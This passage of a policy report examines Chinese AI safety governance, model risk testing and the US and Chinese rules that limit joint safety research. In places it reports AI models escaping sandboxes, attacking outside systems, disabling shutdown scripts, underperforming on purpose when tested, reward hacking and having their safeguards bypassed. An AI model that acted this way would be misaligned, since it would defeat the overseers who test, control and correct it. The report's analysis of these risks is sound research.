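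TC260, the standards committee, brings the two together. It drafts standards under the CAC's guidance and does not inspect models itself. In March 2026 it set up a working group on AI safety and chose Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, as its chair. His vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and a state centre that evaluates information technology security.

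At the group's first meeting, Zhou called on members to anticipate frontier risks and explore international recognition of test results. The priorities that TC260 published a few days later were closer to everyday products, and included the safety of agents, human-like chatbots, technical guardrails and the protection of personal data.

### What tests of the models have found

Concordia AI runs the most regular public check on frontier models in China. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform gives models a Risk Index in four domains: hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, an early report from the platform, found that the highest index any model had reached so far rose within a year by 31% for hacking, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. These figures track only the riskiest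 models and can never fall, so they are weak evidence about the typical model.

OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in all four domains, although they were among the most capable. The index must therefore reflect safeguards as well as capability. The indices of three Chinese model families (DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax) spiked early and later fell, at least in hacking, which suggests that Chinese developers can reduce the risk when they work on it.

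In May 2026 Concordia reported in AI Safety in China that its first-quarter results showed safeguards against misuse improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference on 19 July. In August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

A severalfold rise is much larger than the increases in the early report. But Concordia switched to a new version of the platform in between, so the two sets of figures can't be treated as one trend unless the older models have also been scored on the new version. Concordia has no official powers, so a developer does not have to do anything when its model crosses a threshold on the platform.

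CAICT's published results cover less than its benchmark. In 2025 it reported only on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the security of coding models. Its first results for 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list, and Concordia could not tell when the rest would follow.

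According to Concordia AI, a state-affiliated think tank evaluated coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Chinese products seem to be better at blocking harmful text than at refusing harmful actions, which is roughly what one would expect if regulators had spent years checking text.

### What companies have promised and what they do

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which belongs to CAICT, organised the safety pledge that DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed in December 2024. The text closely followed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers from several countries had made at the AI summit in Seoul earlier that year. In July 2025 companies renewed the pledge under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek did not sign the renewed pledge. In February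 2026, 13 companies signed commitments on agent safety that the alliance had also organised.

Compliance has been poor where anyone has checked it. Some Chinese companies had also signed the Seoul commitments, and AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of them had fulfilled their commitments, though it called compliance elsewhere patchy too. One way to keep such a commitment is to publish a frontier safety policy, which explains which dangerous abilities a company will test for and when it would stop development. In 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that evaluates frontier models, listed twelve developers with published policies, none of them Chinese.

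A Chinese company that published a safety policy today would be copying a standard that the American companies behind it have already loosened. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades leading developers, finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger limit. No company received more than a C- for its preparations against existential risk.

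Chinese companies rarely publish safety results for their models, but some have begun to treat dangerous capabilities as a reason for caution. In August 2026 Z.ai, also called Zhipu, claimed that its GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Z.ai then released the model in stages. Concordia's newsletter reported in October that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a new safety department. Later that month, it reported that Moonshot AI had restricted the use of its Kimi model for cyber offence.

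DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and his co-authors warn in a recent paper that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy", according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Concordia has also described DeepSeek's work against reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task rather than doing it. Companies have commercial reasons to fix such faults, because customers do not want to pay for an agent that cheats. This work shows that Chinese developers have encountered the problem, but not that they would spend money on a risk that did not affect their customers.

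In August 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox, the isolated environment that confines a model during a test. The Korea Times attributes the finding to Frontier Security, an American organisation, and Reuters identifies the sandbox as one of AISI's. Moonshot did not respond when Reuters asked about the incident. This is one of the clearest cases of a Chinese model evading control, and the public learned about it from foreign researchers.

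### TC260's framework in its third version

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* of September 2026 is the best single guide to what Chinese officials include under AI safety. OhmyNews counts 26 research institutes, universities and companies among the framework's drafters. Xinhua's notice lists two bodies affiliated with the regulator, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's centre for data and technology support, so the text probably reflects what the CAC was willing to have published.

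The drafters sort risks into three classes. "Inherent" risks come from flaws in models, data and computing equipment. "Application" risks arise when people misuse AI or it fails in use, and this class now has separate entries for agents and robots. "Derivative" risks are the wider effects on society, the environment and ethics, including the possibility that AI escapes human control. The drafters set out technical countermeasures for each class, then general measures such as controlled trials under a regulator's supervision.

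Successive versions of the framework have treated loss of control more seriously. The 2024 version said it could not be ruled out that a future AI would acquire outside resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added that such a system might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and it made preventing loss of control a principle of the whole framework. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance. He saw the framework as now also meant to protect humanity's long-term survival.

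In 2026 TC260 described the danger as a present one rather than a future one. Under inherent risks, it includes models that deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and gain access to systems without permission. An accompanying box lists reported cases of a model altering or disabling a shutdown script to keep working, models deliberately doing worse once they recognised a test, and models breaking out of isolation and attacking real outside systems. TC260 takes these cases from industry reports and does not name the models. It also says that China should study shared principles for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI.

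Like AISI, the drafters warn that users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, which matters in China because its companies release so many of them. They also criticise closed models, because outsiders can hardly audit rules that one company sets alone.

The most practical advice is in an appendix on agents, which advises organisations to give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, require a person to approve risky operations, and cancel the agent's credentials when they retire it. OhmyNews compares this to personnel management, from hiring to departure. The framework also has five grades of risk, from "low" to "extremely serious". SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that TC260 introduced them in the previous version. An assessor assigns the grade by considering where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how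 widely it has spread.

The document also lists a model's output of illegal information among the harms that attackers or poor training data can cause. In China, illegal information includes political content, so people can cite the document as evidence that China fears free speech as well as runaway AI.

The framework is not binding, but some of its ideas have started to enter standards and regulations. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents. According to Reuters, developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, believes would be the first in the world. The government has done less in other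 areas. It revised the Cybersecurity Law to mention AI, but Concordia AI noted that the change created no new binding obligations for developers.

### What Chinese officials and companies mean by safety

Graylin returned from Shanghai convinced that Chinese frontier laboratories treat safety as a compliance obligation and do not make it a research priority of their own. In his account, they follow the government's rules but already find them burdensome. He says regulators focus on controlling information and pay comparatively little attention to chemical, biological or nuclear misuse.

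The CAC's tests for models support his view. According to Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26*, a substantial part of these tests covers alignment with the Party's definitions of "safety", and the CAC sits directly under the Party's Propaganda Department. Shanghai AI Lab omitted politically sensitive output from its English-language study of July 2025. A foreigner who read only that study would misunderstand what a Chinese company must do to get a product approved.

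The different meanings of *anquan* can appear side by side. When an AI agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly in China in early 2026, three agencies each warned about the kind of harm they exist to prevent. The industry ministry's vulnerability database warned of insecure versions, and the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data. The Ministry of State Security warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation, in a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" whose Chinese title uses *anquan*.

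Triolo attended the same conference as Graylin and thought the old meaning was beginning to change. He had also attended in 2025, and found the discussion of safety much more developed a year later. He called Xi Jinping's mention of AI safety groundbreaking and quoted a leading safety researcher who joked that Xi's comments "could have been written by me".

Xi's words were fairly general. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's English account, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), he asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. He wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control". Immediately afterwards he called for opposition to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a familiar Chinese complaint about American restrictions. The English account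 does not contain the phrase "loss of control", although the Chinese term (失控) caught the attention of foreign specialists.

Arcesati reads the speech cautiously in DigiChina's *Forum*. She sees Xi's distinction between inherent and secondary risks as one hint that he may be worried about flaws in the design of models. But the day before the speech, the Party's top theory journal published an essay that used human control in a wider sense, to mean that people should keep their own judgement and power in an age of AI. A leader could hold that view strongly without having considered a model that resists being switched off. Arcesati also notes that Xi had raised the alarm at a Politburo study session in January, though he was speaking about future technologies in general.

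Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group attaches more importance to where in his remarks Xi placed safety. Chinese leaders used to mention it at the end of their remarks or in a brief list, but this time it was prominent. She thinks decision-makers saw the safety of foundation models (the large general models on which applications run) as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and changed their tone as the models approached the frontier. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

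Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, has made a similar point. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies debate, and suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could "feel the risks" too. If Lu and Xu are right, concern in China will grow as its models improve, and the attitude Graylin described may be temporary.

The regulator's warnings in September 2026 fit that explanation. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes, get around safety limits and attack real systems outside. Concordia reported in its newsletter's headline that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. Tse told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently.

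Wang's examples closely resemble an earlier American accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* reports that some Chinese commentators presented this as another case of dangerous American AI, while others asked how Chinese organisations should protect themselves. A Chinese official who warns about runaway models may therefore be worried about all models or mainly about foreign ones. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, named models from Anthropic and OpenAI as threats to China's critical infrastructure.

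Graylin and Triolo disagree less than they seem to, because they were largely describing different people. Graylin's evidence concerns companies and the officials who license their products, while Triolo's comes from research institutes and the top leadership's language. On present evidence, Graylin is closer to right about what a company must do before it launches a chatbot. Triolo has the better case about the direction of change. The rules for agents are the strongest support for it because they go beyond speeches and place duties on developers.

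### Evidence that would tell the readings apart

A rule that delays a profitable product would be better evidence of concern about loss of control than more speeches, because a leader can give a warning without giving anything up. The mandatory standard for agents will be an early test. If it requires developers to check whether an agent evades monitoring or resists interruption, and bars agents that fail, the concern extends beyond information control. If it deals mostly with forbidden content and user registration, Graylin will have been right about the regulators.

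Companies held back their chatbots in 2023 while they waited for rules that focused on prohibited and politically sensitive material. But there is no publicly known case of a Chinese regulator stopping a model because it was too good at hacking or biology. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium expects more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may release. It would then matter who conducts the tests, and whether Shanghai AI Lab or CAICT gains the right to see models before the public does.

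It would also help if CAICT published its test results on deception and loss of control, not only on agents' everyday failures. Concordia is watching whether TC260's working group issues a new standards plan, since the existing one, from January 2025, still follows the first version of the framework. A plan that included standards for dangerous capabilities would commit engineers and money to the subject.

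China has not passed a comprehensive AI law, and nobody outside the government knows whether or when it will. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI affairs, announced at a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to NDTV's *Explained*. Two influential groups of legal scholars want any such law to address extreme risks. One of them, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would require developers to monitor for catastrophes caused by loss of control. The government has not adopted either group's proposals.

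Arcesati suggests watching whether the speech leads to more technical safety research or to tighter regulation of the industry. More research on how to keep models under control would be hard to explain as censorship. Tighter rules, including export controls on Chinese models, could serve either safety or censorship.

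## Laws and policies that restrict contact

American and Chinese scientists may read and discuss each other's published papers and write new ones together. The two countries' restrictions apply instead to things a joint project usually needs, such as computing power, unpublished files, grants, visas and access to models. Officials wrote most of these rules with weapons, trade secrets or commercial advantage in mind, but the rules also affect safety researchers, who use the same models and work at the same institutions as other AI researchers.

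### Export controls and the entity list

The US Commerce Department requires a licence to export certain goods, software and technical knowledge. Explaining controlled technology to a Chinese student in California also counts as exporting it to China. Americans need licences to send a much wider range of items to foreign organisations on the department's entity list. The department added Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research centre in Shenzhen, to the list in January 2025. The laboratory's entry in the Federal Register (2025) covers everything subject to the export rules, including ordinary office computers, and officials normally refuse a licence.

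In March 2025 the department added 80 organisations from China and elsewhere. Its aims included keeping powerful computers out of Chinese military projects and hindering work on hypersonic weapons, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). One of the 80 was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA. The academy called its listing a "mistake" and demanded that Washington revoke it, according to Chen's *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI*.

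Americans can still work with the academy's scientists because the export rules do not cover published information or fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or security reasons. Americans may send the academy published test questions, download its open models and write journal articles with its staff, but they need a licence to ship it a server or give it a company's unpublished software.

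The fundamental research exemption helps least with the most sensitive safety evaluations. These often rely on secret test questions, and the work may no longer qualify once researchers agree to secrecy. Two laboratories can openly test how well a chatbot refuses rude requests, but probably not whether it can help someone build a biological weapon.

Export controls also limit sales of advanced AI chips to China, to preserve the American lead. They have had some effect. Graylin and colleagues report that practitioners in Shanghai described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind the best. But Chinese companies still train frontier models largely on advanced foreign chips, which they use through partners abroad. Graylin concludes that the controls impose measurable costs but that tightening them further would achieve less, because the industry has adapted.

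The Chinese complaint that scarce computing power leads to less safety testing is plausible, though the people making it have an obvious interest in doing so and Graylin cites no measurements. Some safeguards need computing power for as long as a model is in use. Anthropic, for example, runs smaller AI systems called classifiers alongside its models to detect dangerous requests. Safeguards also need engineers, whose time is scarce. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards against hacking in the month before it released its model Fable 5, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Chinese engineers who are adapting a model to Huawei's chips cannot work on safeguards at the same time.

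However, a laboratory with more chips might use them to train a bigger model. In September 2026 Alibaba announced plans for models of five to ten trillion parameters, several times the size of its current ones. Moonshot AI has reportedly used Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in South-East Asia, yet its Kimi K3 went ahead with the simulated attack in the British and American tests. One case is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Graylin's observation that Chinese laboratories treat safety as a compliance obligation. Scarcity probably makes testing more expensive, but there is no good evidence that relaxing the controls would lead to more testing.

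The Pentagon keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies", which mainly affects its own purchasing. On 8 June 2026 it added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Two weeks later China announced restrictions on 56 American organisations, probably in response, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). The people Graylin met now complain more about such lists than about tariffs, so removal from the lists has become a request in negotiations.

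### A conference applies the wrong list

The US Treasury administers financial sanctions, which are stricter than export controls. Americans may not provide services to anyone the Treasury names as a Specially Designated National. According to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*, the Treasury's sanctions office in 2004 reversed a ruling that would have required publishers to seek a licence to edit certain papers from sanctioned countries.

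The problem returned on 23 March 2026, when NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, released a handbook saying that it could not provide services such as peer review and publication at that year's meeting to people representing sanctioned institutions. According to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to American sanctions. NeurIPS referred authors to a database that contained far more than Specially Designated Nationals. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) counted dozens of Chinese organisations in it, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk.

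The China Association for Science and Technology and the China Computer Federation called for a boycott of NeurIPS and withdrew funding for scientists who wanted to attend. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore who had no connection to any listed institution, refused to review papers. On 27 March NeurIPS apologised and said it had issued the policy in error, Baptista reported for Reuters.

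The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only Specially Designated Nationals and people who represent or are affiliated with them, so most Chinese safety researchers can still submit papers. The page also wrongly places the sanctions office in the State Department instead of the Treasury, which suggests that sanctions specialists did not write the corrected version.

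NeurIPS's legal position ended up roughly unchanged. But three weeks after the apology, The Wire China found that the fallout had persisted and that some Chinese scientists had turned down invitations to help oversee the review process. The four-day mistake had given Chinese institutions a reason to avoid a conference where much safety research appears.

### Conditions on research money

American academics face their tightest limits when they take federal money. Under Section 1286 of a 2018 defence law, the Pentagon lists foreign institutions that it believes put American research at risk. On 23 July 2026 it added Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, according to USC's *Department of Defense (DoD) 1286 List* (2026). Fudan matters to AI safety because its scientists reported in 2024 that some AI models could copy themselves.

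The department cannot fund university research that involves collaborating with a listed institution or using its equipment. The Standard's *US blacklists Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears* notes that the ban applies even to fundamental research, which is exempt from export rules. A professor with a defence grant therefore cannot use it to study self-copying models with colleagues at Fudan, even if they publish their work openly.

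The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of academic computer science, announced in a letter on 8 July that it plans a similar ban for the fiscal year starting in October 2026. According to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*, the ban will draw on 12 government lists. Lead researchers on an NSF grant would not be allowed to hold posts at a listed institution or accept research funding from one during the grant. The lists cover nearly all Chinese research institutions, according to a report in the magazine *Science* excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*.

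Universities already describe the ban differently. Ohio State told its staff that leading researchers may not collaborate with listed institutions on NSF-funded projects. The University of Kentucky's *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* (2026) says that researchers may not collaborate with listed institutions or their employees for the duration of an award, without limiting the ban to NSF-funded projects. A professor with an NSF grant for robotics could still write a privately funded safety paper with someone at Fudan under Ohio State's description, but probably not under Kentucky's.

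Supporters of these limits believe that China exploits openness. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, claims that the department has documented many cases of listed institutions diverting American research money. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argued in *Fox in the Henhouse* that the Pentagon had done a poor and uneven job of protecting the research it funded. The concern is bipartisan. Ro Khanna, a Democrat, told the committee that the Chinese military must not be able to weaponise American research, including "sensitive AI", according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference*.

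In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. A ban on joint academic papers would not have prevented this, because he copied confidential files from his employer. The case for the funding limits is strong where a Chinese partner works on weapons, but much weaker for safety research that both sides intend to publish. A rule based on a partner's name treats both cases the same way. According to *Science*, NSF had previously tried to weigh the risks of each collaboration against its benefits.

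### Visas and the science agreement

A 2020 presidential proclamation bars many Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States on student or exchange visas if they have ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology for its armed forces. It exempts undergraduates and does not cover short business visits, so a scientist barred from a doctoral programme may still get a visa for a conference. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" visas of Chinese students in critical fields. President Trump later said that Chinese students were welcome, so professors who want to hire Chinese safety researchers have to plan for either policy.

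In December 2024, the United States and China renewed their science and technology agreement, first signed in 1979, for five years, but narrowed it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies. US agencies classify AI as one of these technologies, so government scientists cannot count on the agreement for a joint AI safety project. Universities never needed the agreement to work with each other, but it helps them by signaling political support for cooperation. The narrower version suggests that this support extends to fields such as earthquake and weather research, but not to AI.

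### Access to American models

Chinese scientists usually need an account to test an American model, and the leading companies refuse to provide one. OpenAI began blocking API access from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from China or other unsupported regions. Chinese researchers can still read the companies' safety reports and download American open-weight models. Some evaluators also manage to test closed models. Concordia AI's monitoring platform, for example, includes models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

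The companies are partly trying to prevent distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this to Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with them and supports tighter controls, so its claims need independent confirmation. Still, distillation does happen through accounts, so the case for restricting them is stronger than the case for restricting joint papers. Distillation takes a huge number of answers and many safety tests need far fewer, so a company could give vetted Chinese researchers closely monitored accounts with low usage limits without giving them much to copy.

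The US government has also used export controls to restrict who may use a model. It withdrew a general rule on the weights of powerful closed models in May 2025. But on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it ordered the company to cut off access to them for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

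The order came after researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Officials feared that hostile users would do the same. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, Chinese hackers could still find them with a Chinese model despite the order. However, Anthropic had an interest in this result because its product had been suspended.

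The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. The company also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as an uneasy truce. The affair set an awkward precedent for safety researchers, who now have to consider that reporting a weakness in a model may lead to foreign colleagues losing access to it.

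### Chinese rules on travel, secrets and data

In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials worried that travellers would reveal confidential information or that the US government would detain them to gain leverage. The authorities have not published the advice as a rule, so people abroad do not know exactly whom it covers. It still allows video calls and meetings in China or third countries, which helps explain why those places are convenient for talks.

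China's secrecy laws apply to far more people. The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, protects state secrets and other documents and data "related to national security and interests". The state-secrets law, revised in 2024, also covers "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. Published papers are safe to discuss, but a Chinese engineer who wants to tell a foreign friend how a model failed an internal test has no clear way to know beforehand whether the result is protected.

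The rules on data are more precise. An organisation needs a security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad. Regulators broadly define this as data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Since March 2024, data from academic cooperation has been exempt from the main export procedures if it contains neither important data nor personal information. A laboratory can therefore send a foreign partner a public model's answers to standard questions, but records of an AI failure in a power station would probably need an assessment.

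Joint tests of AI models' hacking ability are especially difficult because a capable model may find flaws in real software. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have forbidden people to share undisclosed vulnerabilities with foreign organisations other than the maker of the affected product. If a joint test in Shanghai found a flaw in a German company's software, the Chinese researchers could tell the company but not their American partners.

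Like Washington, Beijing lists foreign institutions. On 24 July 2026, a day after the Pentagon added Fudan to its own list, China put Poland's Wrocław University of Science and Technology on its export control list for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美科技竞争外溢 大学被推向国安前线* (2026), this was the first European civilian university on the list. Beijing gave no reason, but Chinese media pointed to the university's work on military drones.

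### China's proposed export controls on AI

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue, 23 of them related to AI. The public had until 15 November to comment. CNews's *Китай ограничит вывоз технологий* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the rules could be approved before the end of the year. A requirement that exporters register transfers of the listed technologies in advance took effect immediately, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes as unprecedented for a draft.

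The ministries would require a licence to export the weights, source code and other core technology of a frontier model. A model qualifies if it meets any one of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ basic calculations to train it. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached this level, and the largest are at about a fifth of it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above this size, including Kimi K3.
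- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety. A developer could therefore come under the rules because its model did unusually well on safety tests.

The draft would ban exports of some technologies outright. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists among them AI systems that are very good at writing and running malicious code, escaping from sandboxes or copying themselves. These are the abilities that foreign safety institutes most want to examine. The draft would also ban exports of advanced technology for detecting deepfakes in cross-border data and require licences for other strong detectors of AI-generated content, although these are protective tools.

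Foreign evaluators could still do a good deal of work under the proposed controls. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the controls would not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, so the published weights of existing models should stay available. Evaluators can use an interface to measure whether a model gives dangerous answers, but they need the weights to study what happens inside it or how easily someone can remove its safeguards.

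For new open models, the ministries promise "automatic licences". Colville asks whether these will be mere paperwork or a new way to control China's open-source developers. The interim registration form already covers exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk suggests this may refer to open-sourcing or sharing within a company. It could also apply when a laboratory gives unreleased weights to a foreign safety institute free of charge.

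A commerce ministry spokesperson said China's planned AI export controls would prevent misuse and ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The ban on exporting systems with strong hacking skills fits that purpose. Protecting chip designs and more efficient training methods looks more like industrial policy, so safety is probably one of several motives, as it is for the US government. The controls would also require registration, and later a licence, for deals such as Meta's attempted purchase of the AI agent company Manus, which Beijing reversed.

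### Contact that the law permits and institutions avoid

Universities often restrict contact more than the law requires. After the Pentagon updated its list in July 2026, the University of Illinois urged "extreme caution" before starting or continuing even informal collaborations. Researchers who interpret this advice strictly might hesitate even to answer emails, although the funding ban itself applies to research paid for by the Department of War.

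The penalties explain much of this caution. Kentucky told its researchers that NSF, its second-largest federal funder, provides $37.3 million a year and that continued funding depends on compliance. Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026) warns of liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who obtained money through false statements. A university that approves a forbidden project may lose a large share of its research budget, a much greater loss than the paper it gives up by forbidding a harmless one.

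Political pressure adds to the fear. On 17 August 2026 the Department of War told 30 universities to review their foreign collaborations, according to ClearanceJobs (2026). The Jerusalem Post reports that the universities had to submit their findings by 31 August and end "problematic partnerships". Two weeks is hardly enough to study each project on its merits, so the safest choice for an administrator is to cancel any doubtful ones. A bill in the U.S. Congress would also widen the definition of research collaboration to include personnel exchanges, joint supervision of students and anything else a funding agency chooses.

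Dylan Loh, a political scientist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Lianhe Zaobao that scholars in harmless fields may avoid listed universities as a precaution. He also expects academics' unofficial diplomacy to suffer, mainly between America and China. When the Commerce Department put Renmin and Tongji universities on a milder list in 2019, ChinaFile's *The U.S. Recently Erected a New Hurdle to U.S.-China Academic Cooperation* (2019) similarly predicted that American universities would begin to "think twice", though without a sudden halt in cooperation.

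In a 2023 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. About 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 42% were afraid to do research. Many respondents had followed the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that prosecuted academics until 2022. The survey measured fear rather than cancelled projects, covered all sciences, and came before the rules of 2026. For AI safety, nobody has published a count that separates projects the law stopped from projects people abandoned. The best data series on joint papers, by Bucknall and colleagues, ends before 2023.

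### A joint evaluation with Shanghai AI Lab

Suppose a research group at an American university wants to test with Shanghai AI Lab whether AI agents resist being shut down. The group would have to check at least the following:

1. Who pays for the work, including salaries and computers. A defence grant rules out a listed partner, and an NSF grant will do so under the new policy.
2. Whether the laboratory or any participant's employer is on a list. Shanghai AI Lab is not among the Chinese institutions that USC records as new in July 2026, but the group would have to search every relevant list under all the laboratory's names. Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong are among the new entries, and their researchers often write papers with the laboratory.
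3. What the Americans will send. Published tests and results are exempt from export controls, but secret test questions, unpublished company software and hardware may need a licence.
4. Which models the partners will test. Both sides can download open-weight models. The American companies' terms would leave any tests of GPT or Claude to the American side, and the Chinese side might have to register before it shared unreleased weights.
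5. Whether anyone has to travel. A Chinese student may not get a visa, and a senior Chinese scientist may have been advised not to go.
6. What the Chinese partners may disclose. They would have to consider the rules on secrets, important data and software vulnerabilities.
7. Whether the university approves. Its research-security office and lawyers can refuse a project that passes every other check.

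The university itself would probably stop the project. Few computer science groups operate without federal money, and one participant with a second post at Fudan could be enough to worry the university's lawyers. They might well refuse before anyone had asked the Commerce Department or a Chinese ministry for permission.

The group's best chance is to design a project that the rules allow. A private foundation could pay for separate staff and equipment, and the partners could agree to use published tests on open-weight models. Each side would run the tests on its own computers and publish everything. Such a project could show whether two laboratories get the same result when they test an agent for resistance to shutdown. It could not include secret tests for biological weapons or an examination of unreleased models.

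## Which safety research rivals can share

A joint project can be legal but still unwise, since some safety methods also strengthen a rival's products. Bucknall and colleagues ask what a rival could gain or damage through each kind of safety research. They conclude that shared written procedures and methods for checking claims about AI are the easiest to work on together. They consider shared equipment and joint testing of models harder, but do not advise rivals to avoid them.

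### Four risks and four kinds of research

Joint safety research between rivals carries four risks. It could advance AI in general, including its dangerous abilities. It could help the rival more than one's own side, which mainly worries the country in the lead. It could expose secrets from outside AI. For instance, researchers need to know a power grid's weaknesses to estimate how much damage an AI hacker could do to it. Finally, it could give a partner a chance to do deliberate harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

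Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of research against each risk. The ratings are their own judgement, and none is worse than "moderate".

| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
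| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as a standard form for reporting accidents. They score best because their drafters mostly write down what all sides already know, and nobody has to hand over a model. The political danger is that governments and companies sometimes use standards committees to favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues consider such abuse the exception, but they mention Chinese firms that pushed standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, so that China could impose them on foreign companies.

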